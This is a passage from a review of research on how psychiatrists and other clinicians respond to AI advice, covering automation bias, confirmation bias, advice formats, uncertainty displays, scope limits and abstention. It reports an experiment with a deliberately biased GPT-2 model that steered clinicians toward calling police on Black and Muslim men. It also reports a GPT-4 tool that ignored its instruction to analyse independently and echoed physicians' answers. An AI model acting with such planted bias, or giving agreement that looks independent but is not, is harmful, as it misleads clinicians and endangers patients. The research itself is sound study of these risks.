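Fear of blame can also make clinicians refuse advice. *SimClinician* (2025), which describes a simulated setting for testing how psychologists work with AI, cites earlier research in which professionals without clear norms for using AI resisted correct recommendations because they feared for their reputations. Fear of blame could lead to both deference and refusal if clinicians choose whatever they could most easily defend afterwards. Admitting a flagged patient is easy to defend, but prescribing an unusual drug because new software ranked it first may be hard to explain to a colleague.

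### Advice that agrees with the clinician

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, tested triage advice on mental health professionals and on psychology students who knew triage procedures well. Participants read a case and received triage and assessment information from a mock AI system, with different groups seeing different versions. They trusted and accepted the recommendations more when they matched their own initial diagnoses. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their own judgement.

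Bashkirova and Krpan call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. They see a benefit in it, because practitioners who hold to their own views could correct a faulty tool. However, it also removes most of the value of a second opinion.

Suppose a psychologist, Dr Lind, sorts 100 referrals into urgent and routine and gets 80 right. A tool also gets 80 right, and its errors are unrelated to Lind's. Both will be right on 64 referrals and both wrong on 4. They will disagree on the other 32, and each will be right on half of those. If Lind accepts the tool's advice only when it agrees with her, her final score is still 80. If she looks again at the 32 disagreements and settles three quarters of them correctly, her score rises to 88. The tool can improve her score only in cases where her first instinct is to reject its advice.

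Agreement can also do harm. On the four referrals where Lind and the tool are both wrong, the tool's support may make Lind more certain and less likely to notice the error later. There would be more such cases if the developers had trained the tool on past triage decisions by clinicians with the same blind spots. Lind would then find agreement just as reassuring, even though it would be weaker evidence that the decision was right.

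Confirmation bias seems hard to reconcile with the antidepressant experiment, in which wrong recommendations lowered psychiatrists' scores. The results may differ because participants in the triage study had already reached a diagnosis and could compare the advice with it, while the prescribers saw a recommendation alongside the case and may not have formed their own view. The studies also differed in task and participants, so this is only a guess.

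### Psychiatrists' ratings of advice labelled as AI

*Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the supposed source of advice affects how psychiatrists judge it. The 83 participants, psychiatrists and residents in Ontario, Canada, rated AI less favourably than a human colleague, the reverse of what the researchers had expected.

Each participant read notes from four visits by an invented patient with depression and social anxiety. Each note came with a summary and a treatment recommendation. The researchers told about half the participants that AI had produced these and the rest that the patient's treating psychiatrist had written them, though the text was identical. Some of the text was deliberately wrong. At the second visit, for example, the patient was improving on her medication, but the recommendation was to lower the dose. Participants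 rated the summaries and recommendations from 1 to 5.

| Material rated | Labelled as AI | Labelled as psychiatrist |
|---|---|---|
| Note summaries, correct and wrong together | 3.07 | 3.48 |
| Correct recommendations | 3.13 | 3.61 |
| Wrong recommendations | 1.75 | 1.86 |

Correct recommendations scored about half a point lower when labeled as coming from AI. For wrong recommendations, the gap between labels was small and not statistically significant, so the AI label gave little or no extra protection against bad advice. This pattern would likely lead to under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. However, the contrast between correct and wrong recommendations is uncertain, because the difference in the label's effect between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.079).

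Participants may have had a good reason to prefer the human source, because a treating psychiatrist has met the patient and may know things that aren't in the notes. Maslej and colleagues also considered whether participants were reluctant to criticise a colleague. They reasoned that residents would feel this reluctance more, but residents showed no greater preference for the human label than senior staff did.

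The experiment measured opinions and recorded no treatment decisions. In the antidepressant experiment, prescribers rated wrong advice as slightly less helpful but still chose worse drugs after seeing it, so clinicians may follow advice they rate poorly. Attitudes to AI may also have changed since 2023.

Maslej and colleagues also found that participants' preference for the human label was weaker when they rated a summary's accuracy or completeness, which required comparing it with the full note, than when they rated general impressions such as usefulness. Participants may have relied on a rule of thumb about AI until they had to look closely to answer a question. They were also much better at marking down wrong recommendations (1.57 points below correct ones) than wrong summaries (0.65 points below). One of those summaries left out medication side effects and major stresses in the patient's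 life, omissions that a clinician who reads only the summary cannot notice.

### Other reasons for turning down good advice

In surveys, mental health professionals are commonly reluctant to use AI. *Clinician Perceptions of AI in Care* (Stephenson, Eadie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 62 US professionals in late 2024, and 59% of those who answered were uncomfortable using AI to help with assessment and treatment planning. The sample included no physicians, and recruitment was partly through the mailing lists of a digital health company to which three of the four researchers belong. Most of those who were uncomfortable did not use AI in their practice, so the discomfort may fade with use, or it may be what keeps them from using it.

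Using a tool can also lower clinicians' trust in it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes cases in which trust fell sharply after clinicians saw errors, even though the system was performing within its expected limits. Suicide-risk tools are especially likely to lose trust this way. Most of the patients they flag do not attempt suicide, so a clinician following up the flags would see many apparent mistakes even when the tool was working as its developers intended.

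Participants in seven of Bentley and colleagues' ten groups raised the risk of alert fatigue or of becoming desensitised to suicide alerts. Just over half of the 40 participants already thought they received too many automated alerts. Clinicians who have learnt to dismiss alerts will dismiss the correct ones too. They may do so because examining each alert takes too long, which may also be why other clinicians accept every one.

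Professional pride may also lead clinicians to refuse good advice. Some of the cancer-care staff described clinicians who resist effective algorithms because they want the right answer to come from their own knowledge. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from outside psychiatry, but the motive would fit Bashkirova and Krpan's finding about people who claimed more expertise.

### Does experience protect clinicians?

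In several fields outside mental health, more experienced clinicians follow wrong advice less often. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested primary care physicians and medical students on ear infections. On its index of automation bias, values above 1 mean that the AI drew people towards the wrong diagnosis. The index fell steadily from 1.4 among students to 0.9 among physicians with at least 11 years of experience. A second index, for keeping a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice, fell from 1.1 to 0.68. The experienced physicians were apparently better at resisting wrong advice and no more likely to reject correct advice.

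The pathology experiment also found that experienced staff relied less on the AI. Its statistical model predicts that reliance is about 0.18 lower, on the 0-to-1 scale, among staff with over 15 years of experience than among those with under five. But only two participants had under five years. The scale also measures movement towards the AI whether or not the AI was right, so lower reliance could mean better judgement or a general habit of ignoring advice. Rosbach and colleagues accept that experienced staff may underuse accurate advice.

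Any protection is incomplete. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment described earlier cut the accuracy of moderately experienced readers from 81.3% to 24.8%, much closer to the novices' accuracy than to that of the most experienced readers. Maslej and colleagues report that almost a third of radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment with AI and human labels always followed the incorrect advice.

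The evidence from mental health is mixed and thin. Maslej and colleagues found little sign that years in practice helped psychiatrists tell good material from bad. The least experienced group rated correct summaries 0.81 points above wrong ones, compared with 0.20 points for those with 11 to 20 years of practice. That second group had eight people, so the study can't show that experience makes psychiatrists worse. Participants who knew more about AI rated AI summaries lower overall but were no better at telling correct summaries from wrong ones. In the autism experiment, correct and incorrect suggestions affected clinicians who had completed their training differently from those who had not, which suggests that training affects how people use a tool.

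Experience may protect psychiatrists from a tool's errors less than it protects physicians diagnosing ear infections, because expertise depends on feedback and psychiatrists seldom find out whether they were right. Bentley and colleagues note that clinicians are generally poor at predicting who will attempt suicide. Years of practice could therefore increase psychiatrists' confidence more than their accuracy. These studies have not shown that senior staff can catch a tool's errors, so a service that relies on them to do so is making an assumption.

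### Does long use of a tool erode skill?

The clearest clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy. Van Zyl summarises a study of endoscopists who had used AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When they worked without the AI afterwards, their detection rate was 22%, down from 28% before. A comparison over time can't fully rule out other causes, such as a change in patients or workload.

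Van Zyl also cites two studies of people who were not working as clinicians. In a survey-based study of 666 people, those who used AI tools more often scored lower on critical thinking, but weaker thinkers may use AI more. In an experiment at the MIT Media Lab, people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions than those who wrote unaided, and they wrote worse when they lost access to it. Van Zyl treats this as evidence of lasting change in the brain, but the connectivity could equally have been weaker because they were doing less of the work. Essay writing is also very different from assessing a patient.

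There appears to be no comparable study of psychiatric assessment. Van Zyl presents the risk to psychologists as an extrapolation from other fields. The risk would be difficult to measure because psychiatric services have no count of the diagnoses or suicidal intentions their clinicians missed, whereas hospitals can track endoscopists' detection rates from month to month. Researchers could ask clinicians to assess actors playing patients with known conditions, before and after a period of using a tool.

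The skills most at risk would depend on what the tool does. A clinician who edits notes drafted by a tool might get less practice at working out how a patient's history fits together, while one who waits for a risk flag might ask about suicide less often. If those skills declined, the clinician would also get worse at checking the tool, since checking it requires being able to assess the patient without it.

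Trainees may never learn the skills. Van Zyl warns that intern psychologists might take a diagnosis from the software without examining the client thoroughly. This is a prediction, but the problem would be hard to detect in a clinic that always used the tool, because nobody would see how trainees performed without it.

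## Does the way advice is presented change how often its errors are caught?

Presentation can change how often clinicians catch errors, but it is hard to predict whether a given change will help or hurt. In an experiment on mental health emergencies, clinicians followed a biased model when it recommended an action, but showed no sign of following it when it only flagged a risk of violence. In intensive care, however, doctors made better decisions with one direct recommendation than with a list of treatments to avoid. Other designs have clinicians make their own judgement first, or display the tool's uncertainty or the evidence for its output. Researchers have tested these mostly outside mental health, and the designs that help tend to take more time or lose some of the benefit of good advice.

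### Instructions and flags in crisis calls

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts through social media and university mailing lists. Each participant read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, they chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. A wrong choice could be dangerous, because police can put a nonviolent man at risk and a violent man can hurt the medical team.

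For each emergency, the researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion between participants. One group decided without advice. The other four saw advice from GPT-2, an early language model. Two of these groups saw advice from a version that was equally likely to suggest calling the police whatever the man's race or religion. The other two saw advice from a version that the researchers had deliberately biased to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men.

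For each version, one group read an instruction such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". The other group saw a flag for risk of violence only when the model's output favoured police over medical help.

The table gives the clinicians' results as odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. In the two middle columns, a value above 1 means clinicians called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. For example, if clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of African-American men in the same situations. The last column shows adherence, or how strongly a suggestion to call the police raised the odds that a clinician did so.

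| Advice | Clinicians | African-American (vs white) | Muslim (vs religion not mentioned) | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | – |
| Unbiased instructions | 87 | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) |
| Biased instructions | 90 | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) |
| Unbiased flags | 80 | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) |
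| Biased flags | 79 | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |

Clinicians showed no detectable bias without advice. Biased instructions produced significant disparities by both race and religion, but biased flags did not. Non-experts who read biased instructions showed similar disparities (1.55 and 1.72), so clinical training gave little protection.

### How much of the difference came from the wording

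Adam and colleagues conclude that flags left clinicians enough leeway to correct for the model's bias. But finding a significant disparity in one group but not in another does not prove that the groups differ. The study's groups were small, and their confidence intervals overlap for both race and religion.

Judging roughly from the published intervals, the racial disparity was about 1.4 times as large with biased instructions as with biased flags, but the confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so chance could explain the difference. For religion the ratio was about 1.9, with an interval of 1.1 to 3.3, which is modest evidence of a real difference. The evidence for a difference in adherence is much stronger, because the intervals around 2.82 and 0.87 do not overlap.

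Wording may not explain the whole gap in adherence, however. Clinicians in the instruction groups were steered towards either the police or medical help, while those in the flag groups were steered towards the police or saw no message. Two opposing instructions would probably separate decisions more than a flag and no message, even if the wording itself had little effect. A fairer comparison would have included a notice that the model had found a low risk of violence.

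Clinicians also seem to have followed good advice less when it came as a flag. When the model was unbiased, adherence was 1.57 for flags and 2.74 for instructions, though this difference could be due to chance. It is unclear why clinicians gave some weight to unbiased flags and none to biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model recommended calling the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, clinicians might not notice bias against the same men in a tool that raised fewer flags overall.

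The summaries stated race outright and made religion just as clear, for instance by explaining that a man had not been drinking because he was a practising Muslim. Participants may have guessed that the study was about prejudice and guarded against it. Adam and colleagues accept that a subtler cue, such as a name or an accent, might have revealed bias in the group without advice. The researchers created the model's bias by training GPT-2 further on 2,000 short sentences, so the experiment can't show how biased a real triage tool would be.

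A flag in a working hospital may also affect decisions more than a line of text in a survey does. Foltz, Badolato and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Health Flag Use by Race and Ethnicity*, studied aggression flags that social workers, not software, set in a US children's emergency department. Among young people with a history of violence but no other recorded aggression, the social workers flagged 32% of Black patients and 11% of white patients as high risk, though the comparison included only 28 white patients. A high-risk flag reappeared at every later visit, even if staff had since lowered the rating. Foltz and colleagues cite a study of another emergency department that linked flags for past violence with more use of physical restraint. Staff who know what usually follows a flag may treat it much like an instruction.

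### Softer advice in intensive care

The crisis-call result suggests that less prescriptive advice is safer. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a similar idea with 228 US critical care physicians and got a different result. The physicians chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each case came with 14 to 16 possible treatment plans, which five specialists had rated beforehand. The advice came from a real model that performed poorly on these difficult cases.

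Some physicians saw one recommended treatment, others saw two or three options to consider, and a third group saw one to three options to avoid. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose one of the best-rated plans in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.9% for those who saw options to consider and 42.9% for those who saw options to avoid. Only the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically significant. The figure without advice was 47.1%, and no format differed significantly from it, so the trial doesn't show that the recommendation helped.

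Always following the single recommendation would have led physicians to a best-rated plan only 31.8% of the time. The physicians did much better because they often adapted poor recommendations, for example by accepting the suggested fluids but changing the drugs. They still deferred somewhat, choosing the exact recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice, and this increase was no smaller when the advice was poor. Poor advice about which options to avoid also steered physicians away from good treatments. They chose the plans it warned against 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without advice.

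The kind of decision may explain the conflict with Adam and colleagues' result. Someone deciding whether to call the police can't accept only part of the advice. When the system recommended venlafaxine for Marta, Dr Osei could agree that she needed an antidepressant but choose one safer for her heart. An instruction may therefore be less dangerous in prescribing than in a yes-or-no triage decision, although nobody has tested this directly in psychiatry.

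Changing the display doesn't always change behaviour. In the sepsis study *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time whichever display they saw, compared with 33% when they did not see its recommendation. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024), the researchers gave physicians predicted outcomes instead of treatment recommendations because of evidence that prescriptive advice biases decisions more, but they still found automation bias.

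### Asking for the clinician's judgement first

A judgement-first design hides the tool's output until the clinician has recorded a decision, which the clinician can then keep or revise. Osei would have to enter sertraline before seeing venlafaxine at the top of the list, and would then know that the tool's recommendation differed from Osei's own choice.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs meant to make people think before they accept advice. Their paper, *To Trust or to Think*, provides the clearest evidence that such designs help people catch errors. In the study, 199 members of the public had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three quarters of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used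 one of three cognitive forcing designs, in which they had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

When the AI was wrong, participants found the right ingredient only 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, 27% with the forcing designs, and 49% with no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the study does not show that answering first works better than waiting.

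Across all the pictures, participants' accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. By a rough calculation from the published averages, accuracy with correct advice was about 67% with forcing and 72% without it. In a service whose tool was wrong less than a quarter of the time, that loss could outweigh the gain.

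The main trial with doctors found no advantage in having them answer before seeing the AI's analysis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians written diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's analysis at the start. The other wrote down its own diagnoses and next steps, pasted them into the system with the case, read the model's analysis and a comparison of the two sets of answers, and then submitted final answers. Physicians who answered first scored 82% and those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9% better, which was statistically significant.

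In the trial reported in the preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the researchers planted no errors and the model scored about 90% alone, so a design meant to protect doctors from bad advice had little chance to show a benefit. The trial could also reliably detect only a difference of about 10 points or more in overall scores. The researchers had reminded participants that the output could contain errors, which may have made both groups more careful than usual.

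Physicians averaged 688 seconds per case when they went first and 631 when the AI did. That difference could be due to chance, but excluding six physicians who had not followed the procedure raised it to 92 seconds, which was statistically significant. At 92 extra seconds per case, a clinician with 20 cases a day would need about another half-hour.

In the trial, the researchers had instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it apparently did not. In a sample of cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48% of the time when the model had received them, and 3% of the time when it had not. A clinician might take such agreement as confirmation when the model had largely repeated their own answer. Developers could avoid this by generating the tool's output before giving it the clinician's judgement.

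People can write down an answer and still abandon it. The 46 physicians described earlier who answered before seeing a language model's advice gave up about a third of their correct answers when the model was wrong. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), a study of 11 physicians, those who worked in sequence with an AI agreed with it more than those who used it throughout the task. The order of work may not be the cause, because all five physicians who worked in sequence were specialists, while half of the others were residents.

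Mental health clinicians may also reject correct advice. Bashkirova and Krpan found that clinicians trusted triage advice more when it matched their initial diagnosis. Recording that diagnosis first might make them less willing to change it when the tool is right. Even so, judgement-first designs give services a record of what clinicians thought before they saw the advice.

### Showing how uncertain the tool is

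A tool can show its confidence in a recommendation as a percentage, a range or a coloured rating, so that clinicians know which recommendations to check most carefully. It can also withhold a recommendation, which is a stronger response to uncertainty. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, recommend interfaces that make uncertainty visible, though they call the evidence in their meta-analysis preliminary and highly uncertain.

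Direct tests are scarce. Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure, but these participants did no better than those who saw only the explanation. A number may be easy to ignore when accepting the suggestion takes less effort than working out the answer.

The best result with doctors is the 7.6-point gain described earlier, from traffic-light ratings shown with the model's benchmark accuracy. Because the ratings drew on several language models, they were closer to a second opinion than to a tool's confidence score for its own output. The colours and the accuracy figure were shown together, so their effects cannot be separated. Doctors may also have rejected some good advice because it was rated poorly, which an average gain would not show.

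Any such display depends on calibration, meaning that stated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If a tool gives 100 patients a 30% chance of depression, about 30 of them should have it. *SimClinician* tested this on recorded clinical interviews. For depression, it reduced the average gap between stated and actual probabilities from 12.8 to 2.8 percentage points. For post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), the gap remained 17.1 points on average and 68.1 at its worst, which the paper attributes to the small number of people with PTSD in the data. A precise percentage from the PTSD model would mislead clinicians about when to be careful.

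On the 2018 figures for the veterans' programme, an accurate suicide-risk display would show that a flagged patient has about a 5% chance of an attempt or death within 30 days. That is a high risk for a patient, but a busy clinician might find 5% reassuring. None of these experiments tested how clinicians respond to such a number.

### Showing evidence the clinician can check

An explanation can help only if the clinician can compare it with something. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short history and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

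Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the diagnosis with little explanation. The ranked list did not significantly improve accuracy over working alone. The researchers believe the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors because they could check each step against the scan and what they knew.

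But the step-by-step advice was also more accurate. GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis in 80% of cases when asked to reason in steps, compared with 75% for the plain output and 65% for the first item on the ranked list, so some of the improvement may have come from following more accurate answers. The 7.2-point advantage was also no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics. The step-by-step text averaged 189 words, three times the length of the plain output, so radiologists had more to read for each case.

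This result is more encouraging than the antidepressant experiment, in which explanations did not protect prescribers and one kind may have made their choices worse. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed 37 user studies and found similar contradictions over which explanations help and whether experts show automation bias at all. They blame vague task descriptions and too little testing with the systems' intended users.

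In psychiatry, the nearest equivalent to a scan is often the patient's own words or an old letter. A tool that recommended venlafaxine could link to the record of Marta's earlier treatment and to her cardiac history, so Osei could read both in a minute. The links would need to include evidence against the recommendation, or Osei might confirm every statement on the screen and still miss the heart disease the tool had left out.

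### A test environment with simulated psychologists

*SimClinician* is a test environment for designs of this kind in mental health diagnosis. Its dashboard shows a psychologist the patient's questionnaire scores, speech patterns and timed quotations from an interview. An animated face reproduces the patient's expressions and gaze without revealing their identity. The psychologist then sees the tool's estimate of severity and can accept it, raise it, lower it or defer the decision.

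The developers evaluated the tool with simulated psychologists instead of real ones. Using 276 recorded interviews, a program made 480,000 simulated decisions under 48 combinations of settings such as display format, time limits and the simulated psychologist's general attitude. The developers report that an extra confirmation step raised simulated acceptance of the tool's estimates by 22.9 percentage points.

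Accepting an estimate took one click, while changing it required a further confirmation. The simulation modeled this extra step by turning an override into an acceptance whenever the program's calculated probability of overriding fell below a set threshold. The increase in acceptance results largely from this rule, which the developers wrote, so it can't show how a psychologist would react to an extra click.

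The developers present the higher acceptance as an improvement in reliability, but they did not measure whether the accepted estimates were correct. If the tool had underestimated a patient's depression, discouraging overrides would have made the error less likely to be corrected. Upward overrides fell by 2 to 3 points under two of the three simulated attitudes, and the evaluation can't distinguish needless escalations from ones a patient needed. The reported decision time of under 139 milliseconds in 95% of cases measures the software's speed, since no person could read an interview that quickly.

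The developers acknowledge that simulated clinicians can't reproduce expert reasoning, and they propose small pilots with real clinicians to adjust the program's assumptions. The simulated environment could already help a team find software faults before recruiting psychologists. To test whether a design helps clinicians catch errors, the pilots would have to include cases with known mistakes and require the extra step from some participants when they accept a recommendation and from others when they override one.

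## What should a tool be kept from deciding?

A clearer display doesn't make a tool's advice reliable for types of patients or questions it hasn't been tested on. A service can rule out such uses in advance, and developers can make a tool withhold output when its uncertainty is high. The evidence on both approaches is mixed and mostly indirect. Language models gave far fewer wrong psychiatric diagnoses when researchers confined them to narrow questions. But hospital clinicians missed more necessary treatments when a tool withheld its predictions than when they had no tool.

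### The four limits of a scope boundary

The limit on patients defines whose cases the tool may process. A tool tested on adults referred by their family doctors may fail with teenagers, or with people just out of hospital, who may have a much higher rate of self-harm.

The limit on the task specifies which question the tool's output answers. A tool that is accurate about how soon someone should assess a person is not necessarily accurate about what is wrong with that person, or vice versa.

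The limit on action restricts what the tool's output can trigger. A "low urgency" result might only move a letter down the pile that a clinician reads that afternoon, or it might send the patient to a self-help app. The tool is equally accurate in both cases, but a mistake does more harm when nobody reads the letter.

The time limit is how long the validation can be relied on. Validation means testing the tool's output against expert judgement or what later happened to patients. The results go out of date when the developer updates the software, the service changes its questionnaire or the mix of patients changes.

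### A specification for a referral-triage tool

The law sets some limits, as in Illinois, but a service can also set its own. For example, an invented service for adults receives 400 referrals a month. Its tool reads the family doctor's letter and a patient questionnaire, then suggests whether to assess the patient within five working days, four weeks or 12 weeks.

| Limit | Permitted use | A case outside the limit | What happens to the patient |
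|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults aged 18 to 64, referred by a family doctor, who completed the questionnaire in English | Nadia is 17 | The screen shows "not assessed: under 18". A clinician reads her letter the same day and phones her |
| Task | Suggesting how soon the first assessment should take place | Mr Hale's doctor asks whether he has bipolar disorder or ADHD | The tool suggests a waiting time only. A psychiatrist answers the diagnostic question |
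| Action | Ordering the waiting list. A five-day suggestion takes effect at once, and a slower one only after a clinician has read the letter | Ms Reyes has mild symptoms, and a self-help app might suit her | The tool can't close her referral or send her to the app. A clinician phones her and decides |
| Time | Twelve months from validation, or until the software, questionnaire or referral routes change | Tom's referral arrives the day after the service replaces its questionnaire | The service switches the tool off, and clinicians sort every referral until they have retested it |

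The events in the last row matter as much as the twelve-month retest interval. Suppose 40 of the 400 monthly referrals are urgent and the tool catches 80% of them, missing eight. If the local crisis team then closes and urgent referrals double, the tool will miss 16 a month while still catching 80%. An annual retest might not reveal the increase for most of a year.

The software can enforce a limit only if it can read the relevant fact. It can check Nadia's date of birth, but it would miss Marta's heart disease, which is recorded only in a scanned letter. The referral form would need a question about any such condition.

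Limits also add to staff workload. Suppose a service receives 400 referrals a month, and a clinician needs five minutes to check the tool's suggestion or 20 minutes to sort a referral without one. If 60 referrals fall outside the tool's limits, sorting all 400 takes about 48 hours. If the tool's validation lapses, clinicians must sort every referral without it, which takes about 133 hours. A manager facing that increase would be tempted to extend the old validation, so the service should pay for the retest before the expiry date.

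### Do categories of automation track risk?

*A Framework for Automation in Psychotherapy* (Imel, Creed, Kious and colleagues, 2026, *Current Directions in Psychological Science*) proposes a broader classification, with four categories based on how much of the therapist's work the software does. The uses in the last two columns below are invented to show how much risk can vary within a category.

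| Category | What the software does | Lower-risk use | Higher-risk use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Selects replies that people wrote in advance | Reminding a patient of a breathing exercise | Telling a patient that they don't need a clinician |
| B | Evaluates a therapist's sessions | Private feedback for a trainee | Ratings that decide who answers crisis calls |
| C | Suggests wording or interventions to a therapist | Proposing an open question | Proposing an end to a safety assessment |
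| D | Generates replies and treats the patient directly, with varying supervision | Helping a patient practise a skill that a therapist has taught | Treating a suicidal patient overnight with nobody on call |

The categories do track one source of risk, since in category D the patient may read the software's words before anyone has checked them. In the University of Utah's *How far can automation and AI support psychotherapy?*, Vivek Srikumar, one of the framework's creators, asks why anyone would deploy the riskiest version when less risky ones could already help.

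But the categories mainly describe who writes and delivers the words, and a scripted system can do serious harm if it turns away the wrong person. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Therabot Is In* lists other factors in the framework, including the level of clinical risk, the complexity of the judgement and the availability of human backup. Imel and colleagues offer the categories as a guide for further research and have not measured how much harm each one causes. Imel co-founded Lyssn, which develops AI quality-improvement programs for behavioural health services, so he has a commercial interest in category B.

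The referral tool fits none of the four, because it acts before therapy begins. Its specification has to limit the action directly.

### What narrower questions did to overdiagnosis

Narrowing a task can change the number and kind of errors a tool makes. *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, *Psychiatry Research*, 2026) tested three language models on teaching cases from a casebook for the DSM-5-TR, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis.

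In one approach, the researchers asked the models directly for diagnoses. In the other, they turned expert decision trees into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a symptom had lasted a certain time, and the answers led step by step towards a diagnosis. Dolan (2026), in *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions*, reports that the researchers first used some of the 93 cases to refine the wording of these questions, because the models misread clinical terms and confused substance use with medication side effects.

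When asked directly for diagnoses, the best model, GPT-4o, found 76.7% of the correct ones, but only 40.4% of the diagnoses it gave were right. With the decision trees, it found 70.9%, and 65.3% of its diagnoses were right. For a set of cases with 100 correct diagnoses, using the trees would reduce the number of wrong diagnoses from about 113 to 38, and the number of correct ones found from about 77 to 71.

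GPT-4o found slightly fewer diagnoses, a loss that was not statistically significant, but the loss was significant in four of the study's six experiments. Whether fewer false alarms are worth more missed diagnoses depends on what is done with the result. The tradeoff would suit a tool that drafts diagnoses for the record, where a false label can stay with a patient for years. For a screening tool, it might be better to accept the extra false alarms.

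Newer models can do better without the trees. In *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, Sarma (2026) tested four models on 106 cases from the same book. When asked directly, OpenAI's o3-pro found 82% of the correct diagnoses, and 76% of the diagnoses it gave were right, compared with 53% to 63% for the other three models. Sarma also had each model compare its diagnoses in pairs and drop any that another explained better. This raised the share that were right by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model.

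A restriction based on GPT-4o's errors could therefore be unnecessarily tight for a later model, which is another reason to put a date on the restriction. The version of o3-pro that Sarma tested dates from June 2025, and current models may do better still. But these four models differed widely, so a service can't assume that a new one will be good enough.

One of the 106 cases had no diagnosis, and every model gave it at least one. The checking step could not fully correct this because it stops when a single diagnosis remains. Teaching cases also supply fuller information than a clinic usually has, and Sarma told Dolan he would expect much worse performance in the real world. Neither study involved clinicians, so it is unknown whether, if the tool made fewer false diagnoses, clinicians using it would make fewer too.

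### How a tool abstains

A scope boundary excludes cases by features that the service can name beforehand, whereas abstention depends on how uncertain the tool's prediction is for a particular case. Suppose the service has set the referral tool to abstain when the estimated probability that a patient needs an urgent assessment is between 35% and 65%. The tool processes Mr Hale's letter and estimates 52%, so the screen shows no suggested waiting time and displays a notice that the tool is withholding one. A clinician then reads the letter and decides.

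Widening the range in which the tool withholds suggestions removes more errors but leaves clinicians more work. Suppose the tool would be wrong on 100 of 1,000 referrals. Withholding the 200 least certain suggestions might remove 60 wrong ones and 140 right ones. The error rate among the remaining 800 would fall from 10% to 5%, but clinicians would still see 40 wrong suggestions about which the tool was more certain. They would also have to sort the 200 withheld referrals themselves, many of them difficult.

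Missing information is another reason to withhold a recommendation. Correll (2026), in *AI and the Future of Psychiatry*, describes a decision-support system that can't recommend a treatment when it lacks the necessary facts. Instead, it generates questions about, for example, liver problems or past mania. A question about heart disease could have led Dr Osei to Marta's scanned letter. Correll is helping to develop the system, which is already cleared for sale. He gives no trial results for this safeguard.

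Language models can sometimes identify when there is too little information to assess a symptom. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, ten models and 108 early-career clinicians rated three simulated psychiatric interviews. The clinicians tended to infer symptoms that were not there, while the models were more likely to answer "not assessable". The models had only transcripts, whereas the clinicians saw video, but the models still gave this answer more often for symptoms that could be assessed from a transcript (19.4% against 11.4% for clinicians).

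### An experiment with withheld predictions

Developers usually estimate the benefit of abstention by simulation, assuming that when the tool withholds a recommendation, clinicians will handle the case exactly as they would without the tool. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states.

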